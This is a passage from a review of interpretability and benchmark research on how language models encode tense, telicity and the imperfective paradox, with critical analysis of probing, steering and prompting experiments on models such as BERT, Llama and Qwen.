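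Li and Wisniewski concluded that BERT tends to memorise shallow patterns, because it did worse on sentences less similar to its training examples. But the drop was almost the same in both languages, 4 points in Chinese and 3 in French, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because a French translator sometimes has to choose a tense that the Chinese sentence leaves open. No reader could recover the "right" tense from such a sentence alone. Newer models may do better than BERT, although *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) found that they still have trouble drawing inferences from the perfect in Chinese and Japanese. Chinese typically marks the perfect with "le" whatever the tense, and adverbs or context indicate the time.

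Tumurchuluun and colleagues included Thai in their study of Llama-3.1-8B, along with English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Hindi. They extracted short clauses from Universal Dependencies and used conjugation software and hand-written rules to put each one into the simple past, present and future. This gave them 18,580 training sentences and 4,646 test sentences. They made one version of the data with adverbs ("Yesterday, we lacked sufficient information") and one without. Since Thai verbs don't inflect, Thai sentences without adverbs can differ in time only through particles such as "jà" (will). The Thai data therefore also has surface markers, so it doesn't test whether the model can infer time from context.

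The researchers trained probes on the activation of the main verb in one language and tested them on the others. Probes transferred best within a language family, and transfer peaked between layers 20 and 30 of 32. Most probes transferred poorly to Hindi and Thai, although those trained on English and German did moderately well there. In another test, the researchers trained a probe on seven languages and tested it on the eighth. The past tense transferred best. Accuracy on the present and future fell towards chance for the Romance languages and stayed near chance for Thai.

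The probe trained on the other languages failed to recognise the French future, which suggests that the model has no single direction for future time but doesn't prove it. Activations for different languages also differ in ways unrelated to tense, and such a difference can push French sentences to the wrong side of the probe's boundary even when the tense direction is the same. Word order may matter too. Hindi auxiliaries come after the main verb, so the verb's activation can't contain information from them.

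Llama may also share more between languages than other models do. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026) studied words like "any", which English mostly restricts to negative sentences and similar contexts, and their Mandarin counterparts. In seven models, deleting a direction computed from Mandarin disrupted the Mandarin pattern. Only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did the two languages share a direction. The study didn't look at tense, but this result is a reason not to generalise from Llama to other models.

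### Restoring a corrupted tense

To find out where the model uses tense, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used the corrupt-and-restore method. Their prompt starts with a complete sentence: "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple." It then repeats the sentence but stops before the second verb, after "and she". The intact model continues with "ate". Once the researchers added noise to the words that carry tense, it continued with "is". They restored activations a few neighbouring layers at a time, separately for the attention output, two stages of the MLP and the output of the whole layer, and measured the recovery as

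Δp = p(restored) − p(corrupt),

where p is the probability of the correct verb. If noise cut the probability of "ate" from 60% to 10% and a restored activation raised it to 35%, the recovery would be 25 points. They used five prompts for each tense in each language and five samples of noise.

Recovery peaked in the attention output around layer 16 across the languages and tenses they evaluated. A smaller recovery appeared in the MLP near layer 15. They take this to mean that tense emerges in the MLP, that attention reads it in layers 15 to 18, and that later layers carry it forward.

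The prompt already contains "and she ate", so a simpler explanation is that the model copies the word that followed "and she" the first time, without representing tense. The peak at layer 16 may be where this copying happens. Copying could also explain the result from a longer prompt, which had a past-tense sentence, the same sentence in the present, and then the unfinished past-tense one. When the researchers added noise to the past-tense verbs, the answer changed from "ate" to "eats", the verb in the sentence they had left intact. A prompt with different verbs in its two sentences would separate copying from tense, because the model would need a past-tense form that it had not yet seen.

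The researchers argue that because the effects persist without adverbs, the model has an internal representation of tense and doesn't rely on surface cues. But sentences without adverbs still contain other surface cues, such as "-ed", "ate" and "will", and the first sentence of the prompt shows the model which tense to use. The comparison does show that the model can produce a past-tense verb without "yesterday".

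They also describe the information at layer 16 as transferable between languages. But every activation in the restoration experiment came from the same prompt in the same language, so the experiment shows only that the peak falls at a similar depth in each language. The model could use a different code for each language. If restoring an activation from a French past-tense prompt brought back "ate" in the English one, it would be much stronger evidence of a common code.

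### Features for "did", "will" and "yesterday"

The researchers next looked for tense features at layers 15 and 16 with two sparse autoencoders. They used LLaMA Scope, a public autoencoder trained on mostly English text, and trained another on Wikipedia articles in seven languages. They favoured features that weighed heavily in a tense probe and whose directions resembled the vectors of particular tokens. These features aligned with words such as "did", "does" and "will".

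Some of the LLaMA Scope features also aligned with "yesterday" and "earlier", and others with "tomorrow" and "soon". This is the closest the study comes to finding a feature for time. However, the comparison used the vectors with which the model scores next words, so a close match suggests that the feature makes "yesterday" a more likely next word. It doesn't show that reading "yesterday" activates the feature. The features of the multilingual autoencoder, which the researchers later used for steering, aligned more weakly with such words.

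They steered the model on a fill-in task. A typical prompt is "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark". Each tense had 500 test prompts. Simply inserting LLaMA Scope into the model, with no steering, cut accuracy on the past-tense prompts from 81% to 13%, because it reconstructs the activations poorly. The multilingual autoencoder left accuracy almost unchanged. The table shows the English results when they multiplied the activity of the selected features by five, at the layers where each set helped its own tense most:

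| Amplified features | Past prompts | Present prompts | Future prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 39% | 76% |
| "Past", layer 15 | 84% | 36% | 85% |
| "Present", layers 15 and 16 | 72% | 50% | 81% |
| "Future", layer 15 | 83% | 38% | 87% |

The largest gain was 11 points, for both the present and the future. But the "past" features raised accuracy on future prompts by 9 points and on past prompts by only 3. If they had pushed the model towards past-tense verbs, accuracy on future prompts should have fallen. At layer 15, the "future" set also contains every feature of the other two sets, and the researchers acknowledge that some features are not specific to one tense. Amplifying them may help the model match a verb to an adverb in any tense.

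Setting the "past" features at both layers to zero reduced accuracy on past prompts only slightly, from 81% to 78%. The researchers suggest that other features compensate. That may be right, but they still have not shown that these features are necessary for tense.

The unsteered scores are informative in themselves. In these prompts the adverb is the only clue to the tense, and the model chose the right form for 81% of the past prompts and 76% of the future ones. So it does connect "yesterday" with past-tense verbs. It could do so through a common feature for past time, or through a learned association between certain adverbs and certain verb forms. (The present score of 39% is close to the 33% expected from guessing. If those prompts began with "usually", as the present-tense training sentences do, "barked" would often be acceptable too.)

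### Why the future stands out

When the researchers plotted the autoencoder activations of English sentences in two dimensions, the future sentences formed a tight cluster, while past and present sentences mixed. They attribute this to the word "will", which appears in every future sentence. The past tense has "-ed" and many irregular forms, and the present alternates between the bare verb and "-s". On this account, the future sentences cluster because English marks the future more uniformly, not because the model represents future time better than past time.

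The researchers recorded the activation of the main verb, not of "will". The verb "lack" is the same token in "we lack" and "we will lack", so its embedding is identical in both. Yet the present and the future ended up further apart in the plot than the present and the past, where the tokens differ. Attention must have brought in information from "will", so the future cluster reflects more than the spelling of the verb. It may still reflect only that the verb comes after "will". Adding sentences with "is going to", or with a present-tense verb and "tomorrow", would show whether the cluster includes other ways of talking about the future.

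Tumurchuluun and colleagues amplified the features they had found in English while the model did the fill-in task in German. The "past" features raised accuracy on past prompts from 63% to as much as 68%, and the "present" features raised accuracy on present prompts from 60% to 72%. The "future" features never raised accuracy on future prompts above the original 44%, and at the highest amplification accuracy fell to 36%. The researchers suspect this is because "wird" (will) can stand far from the main verb in German.

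The scoring may be part of the problem, because some of the answers it counts as errors may be good German sentences about the future. *Pragmatic information in translation* (2020) explains that German commonly uses the present tense for the future, usually with a time phrase such as "morgen" (tomorrow). If the German prompts follow the English pattern, "Tomorrow the dog ___" has two acceptable answers in German, and the test accepts only the one with "wird". The setting that lowered accuracy on future prompts to 36% also raised accuracy on present prompts from 60% to 69%, as one would expect if the model was choosing the present tense more often.

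### Present-tense verbs about the future

As in German, a present-tense verb in Polish can refer to the future. *Temporal Information and Event Markup Language* (2021) notes that such a verb can go with "tomorrow" but not with "yesterday", and its scheme for annotating events records the time a sentence is about separately from the form of its verb. Some Polish verbs have present-tense forms that always refer to the future. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (Orzechowska and Baayen, 2026) gives the example of "robię" (I am doing), which becomes "zrobię" (I will do) when a prefix makes the verb perfective, presenting the action as complete. The ending stays the same, so a feature for present-tense endings should respond to both words, while a feature for future time should respond only to "zrobię".

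*Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (2026) counts "We are buying a car tomorrow" as future, and warns that raters can find present-tense sentences about the future difficult to label. This may be one reason why interpretability datasets leave such sentences out.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that an expression of time can set the tense of a verb. The study used prompts such as "In 1960 there", which contain no verb to copy. Models continue this prompt with "was", whereas later years lead to "is" or "will". In OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the researchers found a single direction at the last token of the year that controls the choice. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a different year,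 the tense changed to match. But in the early layers, values from four-digit numbers that were not dates worked more than 90% of the time, so the direction may represent the number itself rather than the time the sentence is about. The researchers also counted present and future verbs together, because a sentence that begins "In 2025 there is" can still refer to the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

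No published experiment appears to have separated present from future time inside a model while holding the verb form constant. English has sentences for all four combinations:

| | About the present | About the future |
|---|---|---|
| Present-tense verb | The train is leaving now. | The train leaves at five tomorrow. |
| "Will" | That will be the postman at the door. | The train will leave at five. |

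Researchers could train a probe on ordinary sentences, where verb form and time agree, and then test it on "The train leaves at five tomorrow" and "That will be the postman at the door". A probe that tracks word form would label the first present and the second future, while one that tracks time would do the opposite. The future sentences used for training should not contain "tomorrow", or the probe could learn to detect that word instead. The researchers would also have to read the activation at the end of the sentence, after "tomorrow".

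A German example from *Pragmatic information in translation* suggests an even stricter test. "Ja, ich komme" (Yes, I'm coming) refers to the future when it answers "Kommst du morgen?" (Are you coming tomorrow?), though nothing in the answer itself marks the future. When it answers "Kommst du jeden Tag?" (Do you come every day?), the same three words describe a habit. To pass, a probe trained only on sentences with "wird" and no adverbs would have to give "komme" a higher future score after the first question than after the second.

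## Do models represent whether an event has an endpoint?

Telicity is whether an event has a built-in endpoint. English has no word or ending for it that a probe could detect, as it can detect "will" or "-ed" for tense. Readers infer telicity from the verb, its object and the rest of the sentence, so it is a good test of whether a model combines words into a meaning. Most experiments on it date from 2020 to 2024 and tested models that newer ones have long since surpassed, such as BERT and GPT-4. The scores are out of date, but the problems with measuring telicity remain.

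### How an endpoint arises

"Ate an apple" is telic because eating uses up the apple bit by bit, and the event is over when the apple is gone. "Ate apples" is atelic because it gives no amount, so the eating could always go on. The linguist Manfred Krifka traced the difference to a property of the object. A description P is quantized if nothing that fits it has a smaller part that also fits it:

if P(x) and y is a proper part of x, then not P(y).

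"An apple" is quantized because half an apple is not an apple, while "apples" is not quantized because part of a pile of apples can still be apples. With a verb like "eat", each part of the event corresponds to a part of the object, so the event is quantized if the object is. Part of eating an apple is not eating a whole apple, but part of eating apples is usually still eating apples. Pushing a cart doesn't use up the cart, so changing "push carts" to "push three carts" doesn't add an endpoint.

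Other words can add an endpoint. "Hammered the metal" is atelic, but "hammered the metal flat" is telic because "flat" describes a result that completes the event. Context can also decide between two readings. "John read the book" leaves open whether he finished it. Adding "and he has not finished it" makes the reading atelic, while adding "but Mary has not finished it" makes it telic, because the contrast implies that John has finished.

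### Choosing between "in" and "for"

Zhao, Ngui and colleagues (2021), in *Do pretrained transformers infer telicity like humans?*, turned the linguists' "in an hour" test into a fill-in-the-blank task. They gave people and models sentences such as "John built three houses ___ 10 months" and compared how often each preferred "in", which suggests a telic reading, to "for", which suggests an atelic one. Fifty-nine native speakers answered the English questions. The models were the base and large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. These models learn by filling in masked words using the words on both sides, so they needed no further training for the task.

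| Cue | Atelic and telic example | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | swam / died | as linguists predict | as linguists predict |
| Object | built houses / built three houses | as linguists predict | mostly as predicted, but too much "for" after "a" and "the" |
| Result phrase | hammered the metal / hammered the metal flat | "in" when there is a result | no preference for "in" when there is a result |
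| Context | "and he is still baking it" / "which is faster than he expected" | as linguists predict | mostly as predicted |

The researchers then replaced the verbs and nouns with invented words, so that neither the models nor a new group of 60 people could rely on knowing the verb. In one pair of sentences, John did something to "it" either "in" or "for" five seconds. One sentence ended "but Mary has not finished it" and the other "but he has not finished it". People preferred "in" when the sentence mentioned Mary and "for" when it didn't. None of the four models preferred "in" in the sentence with Mary, though three leaned further towards it there than in the other sentence. BERT-base did the reverse.

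The models relied more on the unit of time. The researchers varied it between seconds, hours, weeks and years, and both people and models generally chose "for" more often with longer units. They then fitted a regression to the answers and measured how much more variation it left unexplained without each cue. For people, the unexplained variation rose by 155 without the context and by 8 without the time unit. For RoBERTa-large, it rose by 86 without the context and by 211 without the time unit. Result phrases gave a similar contrast, although with invented words even people showed no overall preference for "in" after a result phrase. For objects, the models were more like people and relied more on the form of the noun phrase than on the time unit.

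This may be because "for years" is common with many different verbs, and the model may default to such phrases when the verb is unfamiliar. Familiar wording could also explain some of the models' successes with real verbs, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model could fill in the blank without understanding telicity. They suggest asking instead how long John takes to finish a book. The answer is at most an hour if he read it in an hour, but an hour or more if he read it for an hour.

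### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Another way to study telicity is to train a classifier on labelled sentences, but a high score may only mean that the classifier has memorised the verbs. *Aspectuality Across Genre* (Kober, Stone and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in a dataset of states and events. Only about 900 of its 4,500 verbs occurred with both labels. A classifier given only a fixed vector for the verb reached an F1 score of 0.84 for states. On a smaller dataset, in which each verb had both labels about equally often, that score fell to 0.44. Adding the vectors of neighbouring words raised it to 0.63. Function words such as determiners and prepositions tended to be more informative than nouns or adjectives, as one would expect if "a" and "across" help determine aspect.

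In *About Time* (2022), Metheniti, Van de Cruys and Hathout fine-tuned several transformers on two distinctions in English and French: whether an event has an endpoint (telic or atelic), and whether a verb describes a state or an action. They concluded that the models captured both adequately. BERT models did best, but verb tense and word order biased the predictions, even though neither determines whether an event has an endpoint. Building a gazebo, for example, has one in any tense. Friedrich and colleagues note in their survey that the models were also highly confident whether or not they were right. At the time, they knew of no study that had looked inside a model to find out how it handles aspect.

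Two years later, Ma (2024), in *Evaluating Lexical Aspect with Large Language Models*, used the English sentences to test six chat models, which had to answer questions such as whether a sentence had "telic" or "atelic" aspect. For comparison, Ma also retrained the best BERT model from the earlier study. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Telic or atelic | State or action |
|---|---|---|
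| GPT-4 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 68% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 64% |
| Mixtral | 59% | 62% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 53% | 67% |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 52% | 54% |
| BERT-large, trained on the task | 88% | 96% |

Ma suggests that the chat models may be unable to detect such deep features without further training. But the questions and labels may explain part of the gap. For the second distinction, the prompt asked whether the aspect was "durative or stative", as if these were opposites. In standard terminology states are durative too, because they last, so a model that applied the terms correctly could choose either label for a state.

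Some of the labels are also doubtful. The dataset labels "Should be alright then" as durative, meaning an action, and Ma counts Mixtral's answer that it describes a state as an error. Another item, a caption about "a TV mounted above a fireplace", is labeled telic, but GPT-4 answered that it was a noun phrase without a clear aspect. That answer is reasonable, because the caption describes where the TV is, not an event of mounting it. BERT could learn the dataset's conventions from its training examples, whereas the chat models saw no examples.

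The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Ma told GPT-4 which verb to consider, it corrected 106 of its answers about states and actions but changed 25 correct answers to wrong ones. These scores are weak evidence about what the models represent, because a model with a stable representation of aspect might still apply linguists' terms for it inconsistently.

### Adding and removing boundedness in Russian

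In Russian, every verb is either perfective or imperfective. The perfective presents an action as a whole, including its end. For example, "pisat'" (to write) is imperfective and "napisat'" is perfective. The perfective is close to boundedness and often, but not always, coincides with telicity. *Zero-shot Cross-Linguistic Learning of Event Semantics* (Alikhani, Kober and colleagues, 2022) collected photo captions in six languages. All the Russian captions were imperfective, because nearly all described the present and Russian perfective verbs can't describe the present. Yet 22% of them were telic, since someone in a photograph may be in the middle of an action that has an endpoint.

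Katinskaia and Yangarber (2024), in *Probing the Category of Verbal Aspect in Transformer Language Models*, studied how BERT and RoBERTa choose between the imperfective and perfective forms of Russian verbs. Some contexts allow only one form. The adverb "dolgo" (for a long time), for example, requires the imperfective "čital" (was reading) rather than the perfective "pročital" (read to the end). In other contexts, which they call alternative, either form is correct. "Ty čital etu knigu?" means "Have you read this book at all?", and "Ty pročital etu knigu?" means "Have you finished this book?" BERT was much less certain about the form in alternative contexts, which tend to lack explicit clues to whether the action is bounded.

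The researchers also changed the models' activations to make a bounded action unbounded, or the reverse, and measured the effect on the choice of verb. Adding boundedness made the models favour the perfective, and removing it had the opposite effect. They found that the models encode aspect mostly in their final layers. Training only the last layers of BERT to predict aspect was faster and more effective than training the whole model.

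Altering the feature changes the choice of verb in the direction that Russian grammar predicts, but the feature could represent either bounded situations or perfective verb forms. Its location in the final layers is compatible with both, since those layers determine the model's next word. To distinguish them, researchers could make the same change and then ask the model a question whose answer contains no perfective verb, such as whether any pages are left to read.

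The experiment also concerns boundedness, not telicity. The English aspect directions that worked for steering, discussed earlier, were those for the progressive and the perfect, which likewise change how a situation is presented without giving it an endpoint. Neither result shows that a model has a feature that distinguishes eating apples from eating an apple.

*RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models with up to 13 billion parameters on pairs of Russian sentences. In each pair, only one sentence is grammatical. The aspect pairs include perfective verbs in contexts of duration or repetition, where the perfective is ungrammatical. The researchers report that widely used models for Russian do worse than people on tense, negation and several other phenomena, but they don't mention aspect in their summary of the weak points. A model can pass many such tests by learning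 which adverbs go with which verb forms, so these pairs test alternative contexts least of all.

### GPT-2 as a judge of telicity

Newer research has continued to use older models. In September 2026, Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke (2026), in *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition*, used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to label the telicity of English utterances by children and by adults talking to them. The utterances came from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations. For an utterance of n tokens, they computed

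ΔS = [S(utterance + "for an hour") − S(utterance + "in an hour")] / (n + 3),

where S is the total surprisal, the sum of −log₂ of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If ΔS is positive, "in an hour" is the more likely ending and the utterance counts as telic. The utterance's own tokens contribute equally to both terms and cancel out. Suppose that after "he ate apples", "for an hour" has a surprisal of 9 bits and "in an hour" 12 bits. Then ΔS is (9 − 12) / 6, or −0.5, and the label is atelic.

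This is the "in"/"for" test again, with some of the same weaknesses. "In an hour" can also mean "an hour from now", and GPT-2 may assign a higher probability to one of the two phrases in general. The researchers therefore asked three linguists to judge 200 utterances. GPT-2's labels matched the linguists' judgements for 70.5% of them, but 154 of the utterances were atelic, so labelling everything atelic would have scored 77%. GPT-2 correctly labelled only 21 of the 46 telic utterances and wrongly labelled 34 atelic ones as telic. A more lenient comparison gave 87.5% agreement.

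Xia and colleagues next trained simple classifiers to predict GPT-2's labels from 12 features, such as the verb's class and whether a determiner follows it. The classifier for children's speech matched GPT-2's labels 100% of the time and relied almost entirely on the determiner. For adults' speech, the presence of a determiner had no significant effect, and verb class mattered more. That classifier was 93% accurate but found only 48% of the utterances that GPT-2 had labelled telic. The researchers conclude that children first use determiners as a guide to endpoints and later learn to combine them with the verb's meaning.

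The perfect score for children's speech is a reason to doubt this. If a determiner after the verb always makes an utterance telic, "I want the ball" would be telic even though wanting is a state, and "he fell down" would be atelic even though falling down has an endpoint. A rule without exceptions probably reflects how GPT-2 and the procedure label short utterances more than what children know. The study offers a way to label large collections of text, but its evidence that GPT-2 recognises endpoints is weak.

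*The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models on a related question, whether "was building" implies "built". None of the studies described here examines how a model released after 2024 represents telicity internally.

### Where people disagree

Comparing models with people is difficult partly because people disagree. Linguists treat "died" as clearly telic, yet 52.5% of the participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment preferred "John died for 10 minutes". They may have imagined that someone revived him. The three linguists who judged the CHILDES utterances all agreed on only 43.5% of them. Some accepted "I ate an apple for an hour" as a description of someone who didn't finish the apple, while others rejected it.

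Languages also differ in how strongly a bounded object implies an endpoint. Xia and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Angeliek van Hout in which Dutch adults gave sentences with bounded objects a telic reading about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for English-speaking adults. English speakers may therefore treat "an apple" as a hint, but not proof, that the eating reached its end. A good model of English should also be uncertain in such cases. By that standard, BERT's uncertainty in the Russian alternative contexts is appropriate, and the trained telicity classifiers are overconfident. Their overconfidence may come partly from the training data, which gives each sentence a single label even when readers would accept two.

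### Telling a combined meaning from a sum of words

Perfect accuracy on "ate apples" and "ate an apple" wouldn't show that a model combines the words. Suppose a linear probe is applied to the sum of the word vectors, as in the embedding-layer baselines for tense. If "ate" adds 1 to the probe's score, "a" or "an" adds 1 and all other words add nothing, then "ate an apple" scores 2, "ate apples" and "pushed a cart" score 1, and "pushed carts" scores 0. A threshold of 1.5 correctly identifies "ate an apple" as the only phrase with an endpoint, without relating the verb to its object.

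The sentences about who finished the book can provide a stricter test. There are four of them: "Anna read the book, but Ben has not finished it" and the three variants made by changing the names. The reading is telic when the names differ and atelic when they are the same. Suppose Anna's name adds a to the probe's score and Ben's adds b. Apart from a constant, the sentences with one repeated name score 2a and 2b, and both sentences with two different names score a + b. Since a + b is halfway between 2a and 2b, it can't be above a threshold that both of them are below. No probe that adds up the names' contributions in this way can classify all four sentences correctly, however much training it gets.

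A probe on the final full stop in a later layer could succeed only if the model had related the two names to each other. The probe would first have to learn telicity from ordinary sentences, because otherwise it might learn only to check whether the names match. Researchers could then copy the activation of that full stop from a telic sentence into an atelic one and ask the model whether Anna still has pages left to read. If the answer changed from yes to no, the model would be using a representation of the endpoint that did not come from any single word.

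## Do models know that an unfinished event may never have been finished?

If a boy was running in the park, he ran in the park. But if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that he built one, because he may have stopped before finishing. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox. It is a more demanding test than choosing between "in an hour" and "for an hour", because a model has to draw a conclusion from telicity as well as detect it. Similarly, "The engineer was fixing the code" leaves open whether she fixed it, and therefore whether it works.

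### Dowty's account

Any stretch of running is itself running, so a boy who was running had already run. The carpenter's case is harder to explain. "Was building a gazebo" seems to mean that an event of building a gazebo was under way, but if a storm destroys the frame, there is never a gazebo. It is then unclear why the sawing and hammering counted as building a gazebo rather than a shed.

In 1977 the linguist David Dowty proposed an answer based on possible worlds, which *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* summarises. He called a world an inertia world if events in it take their course without interruption. In simplified form, his rule is

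PROG(φ) is true in world w at time t if φ is completed in every world in Inr(w, t),

where φ is an event description such as "build a gazebo", PROG(φ) is its progressive form, and Inr(w, t) is the set of worlds that match w up to t and then continue without interruption. The actual world need not be in that set. In the worlds where no storm comes, the carpenter finishes the gazebo, so "he was building a gazebo" is true. In the actual world the storm comes, so "he built a gazebo" is false.

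If the storm was already on its way while the carpenter worked, a world that carried on as before would include the storm, and he would not finish there either. Yet he was still building a gazebo. "Without interruption" therefore has to mean that nothing stops the work, not even something already in motion.

On this account, a reader who concludes from "was building" that a gazebo now exists has assumed that nothing went wrong in the actual world.

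### Testing seven small models

Bolei Ma and Yusuke Miyao turned the paradox into a test called ImperfectiveNLI. They chose 100 verbs for events with an endpoint and 100 for events without one, then wrote two premises for each verb, one with an interruption and one without, for a total of 400 items in four groups. The model has to decide whether a conclusion in the simple past follows from the premise.

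| Group | Premise | Conclusion | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the half-finished frame. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | False |
| B | The athletes were running on the track, but a hailstorm began. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |
| C | The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Unknown |
| D | The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | True |

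They tested seven open-weight models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician, use only the text and make no common-sense assumptions. The model had to answer "True", "False" or "Unknown".

Group C is the test of the paradox itself. Ma and Miyao define the bias rate as the share of group C items that a model answers with "True", as if the event had reached its end. They also define an awareness gap:

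gap = (accuracy on group D) − (bias rate on group C).

A model that handled both groups perfectly would have a gap of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that treated all verbs alike would have a gap near zero. Llama-3.1 was right on 98% of group D but also answered "True" to 98% of group C, so its gap is 0.98 − 0.98 = 0.00. For Qwen2.5 the gap is 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44. These are the results with the basic prompt:

| Model | Correct, A | Correct, B | Correct, C | Correct, D | Bias rate | Gap |
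|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

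A program that always answered "True" would get every item in groups B and D right, so high scores on those groups don't show skill. DeepSeek's results are close to what that program would score.

Ma and Miyao call the pattern a teleological bias, a tendency to treat people's goals as achieved. They suspect it comes from the training text, since writers tend to mention a goal when someone achieves it. They also suggest that the models follow a crude rule that "was V-ing" always means "V-ed". This is a different explanation, because a model could follow that rule without any bias about goals. It may simply answer "True" when the conclusion repeats the words of the premise.

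The dataset lacks two kinds of item that could show whether a model is predicting success or relying on repeated words. A model that predicts success should also accept "There is now a finished gazebo", which shares few words with the premise. If the model relies on repeated words, it should accept "The carpenter built a gazebo" even when the premise is only that he was thinking about building one.

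### When the text reports an interruption

The models gave the expected answer between 3% and 47% of the time in group A, where the premise reports an interruption. Ma and Miyao conclude that the expectation of success is strong enough to override the text.

Their figures don't quite establish this, because they show only how often the models answered "False" in group A. The remaining answers could be "True" or "Unknown". An answer of "Unknown" doesn't imply that the gazebo exists. It may even be justified, because the carpenter could have started again after the storm, and the prompt told the models to accept only what the text guarantees.

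The interruption clearly affected some models. Without it, Llama answered "True" 98% of the time. With it, Llama answered "False" 47% of the time, so at most 53% of its answers were "True". Gemma and DeepSeek gave the expected answer to 3% and 4% of the items, and their published scores don't show whether the interruption made any difference.

### Prompts that overcorrect

Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts. A definition prompt stated the rule, using "was building" and "was running" as examples. A step-by-step prompt had the model consider whether the action had an endpoint and whether anyone had completed it. A counterfactual prompt, inspired by Dowty's account, had the model first list three scenarios in which the action happens but the result does not follow. Averaged over the seven models, the results are:

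| Prompt | Bias rate | Correct, D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Definition | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Step by step | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The last two prompts reduced the bias, but they also made most models less likely to conclude that athletes who were running had run. With the counterfactual prompt, Llama's bias rate and its group D accuracy were both zero. The gap between them was therefore 0.00, the same as with the basic prompt, even though Llama had gone from accepting nearly every conclusion to accepting none. A low gap is hard to interpret without the group D score.

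Ma and Miyao describe this as a calibration crisis, in which the models can't adjust their scepticism to the verb. The prompts are probably part of the cause. For the athletes, the counterfactual prompt requires three scenarios in which they were running on the track but did not run on it. No such scenarios exist, so a model that follows the instruction has to invent some and then take them into account when it answers. The step-by-step prompt includes the question of whether someone completed the action, which makes sense for building a gazebo but not for running. In one quoted answer, a model reasons that the running was still going on, or at least was not described as complete.

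The definition prompt doesn't mislead in this way, and it gave the largest average gap. It cut Llama's bias rate from 0.98 to 0.45 without lowering its accuracy on group D. It raised Qwen's gap to 0.63 but lowered its accuracy on group D from 0.97 to 0.72. It hardly changed Mistral's and DeepSeek's results. With this prompt, Llama also began wrongly answering "False" to 19% of group C, as if "was building" meant that the carpenter had failed.

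(Some of the counterfactual results contain an error. According to the paper, Llama answered "Unknown" to 97% of group C and "False" to 33% of it, which adds up to more than 100%.)

### Larger models do better

To see whether size matters, Ma and Miyao gave the basic prompt to five versions of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Correct, A | Correct, C | Correct, D | Bias rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
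| 1.5 billion | 0.21 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 14 billion | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 32 billion | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 72 billion | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The smallest model accepted every conclusion in groups C and D. The 32-billion-parameter model accepted 9% of the conclusions in group C and 92% of those in group D, without being given any explanation of the rule. The bias in the smaller models is therefore not caused by a limit of transformers in general.

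The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion one, and the largest model slightly worse than the 32-billion one, although Ma and Miyao call the improvement monotonic. With 100 items in each group, such small differences may be due to chance. Ma and Miyao also describe the jump between 14 and 32 billion parameters as the emergence of a new ability, but five models from one family are too few to show whether the ability appears suddenly or the 14-billion model happens to be weak.

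The two largest models still gave the expected answer for only about half of group A. Since they answered "Unknown" so readily in group C, they probably did the same for many of the interrupted events. If so, the labels counted those answers as wrong, but the models had not assumed that the events were completed.

The paper appeared in 2026, but Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the leading systems are now far more capable. The bias rates of 0.9 and above come from small models with a particular prompt, so they are weak evidence of how newer systems would answer.

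### Do models encode the distinction but fail to apply it?

Ma and Miyao also argue that the models internally encode the difference between an ongoing process and its result, and that the error arises only when the models choose an answer. If so, failing a benchmark would not show that a model lacks this representation.

Their evidence is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a model computes for phrases such as "was building" and "built". They measured this for four classes of verbs with an endpoint: 44 verbs for a change of state, such as "melt"; 39 for creation, such as "build"; 9 for consumption, such as "eat"; and 8 for motion to a goal, such as "cross". They then compared the similarity for each class with the models' bias rate for that class.

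Ma and Miyao found less bias where the two forms were more alike, the opposite of what one would expect if the models confused them. Motion verbs had the highest similarity, with a median of about 0.88, and the lowest bias. Creation verbs had a similarity of about 0.85 and more bias. Across the four verb classes, the correlation between similarity and bias was −0.97. They conclude that the model distinguishes building from having built, but that its expectation of success overrides this distinction.

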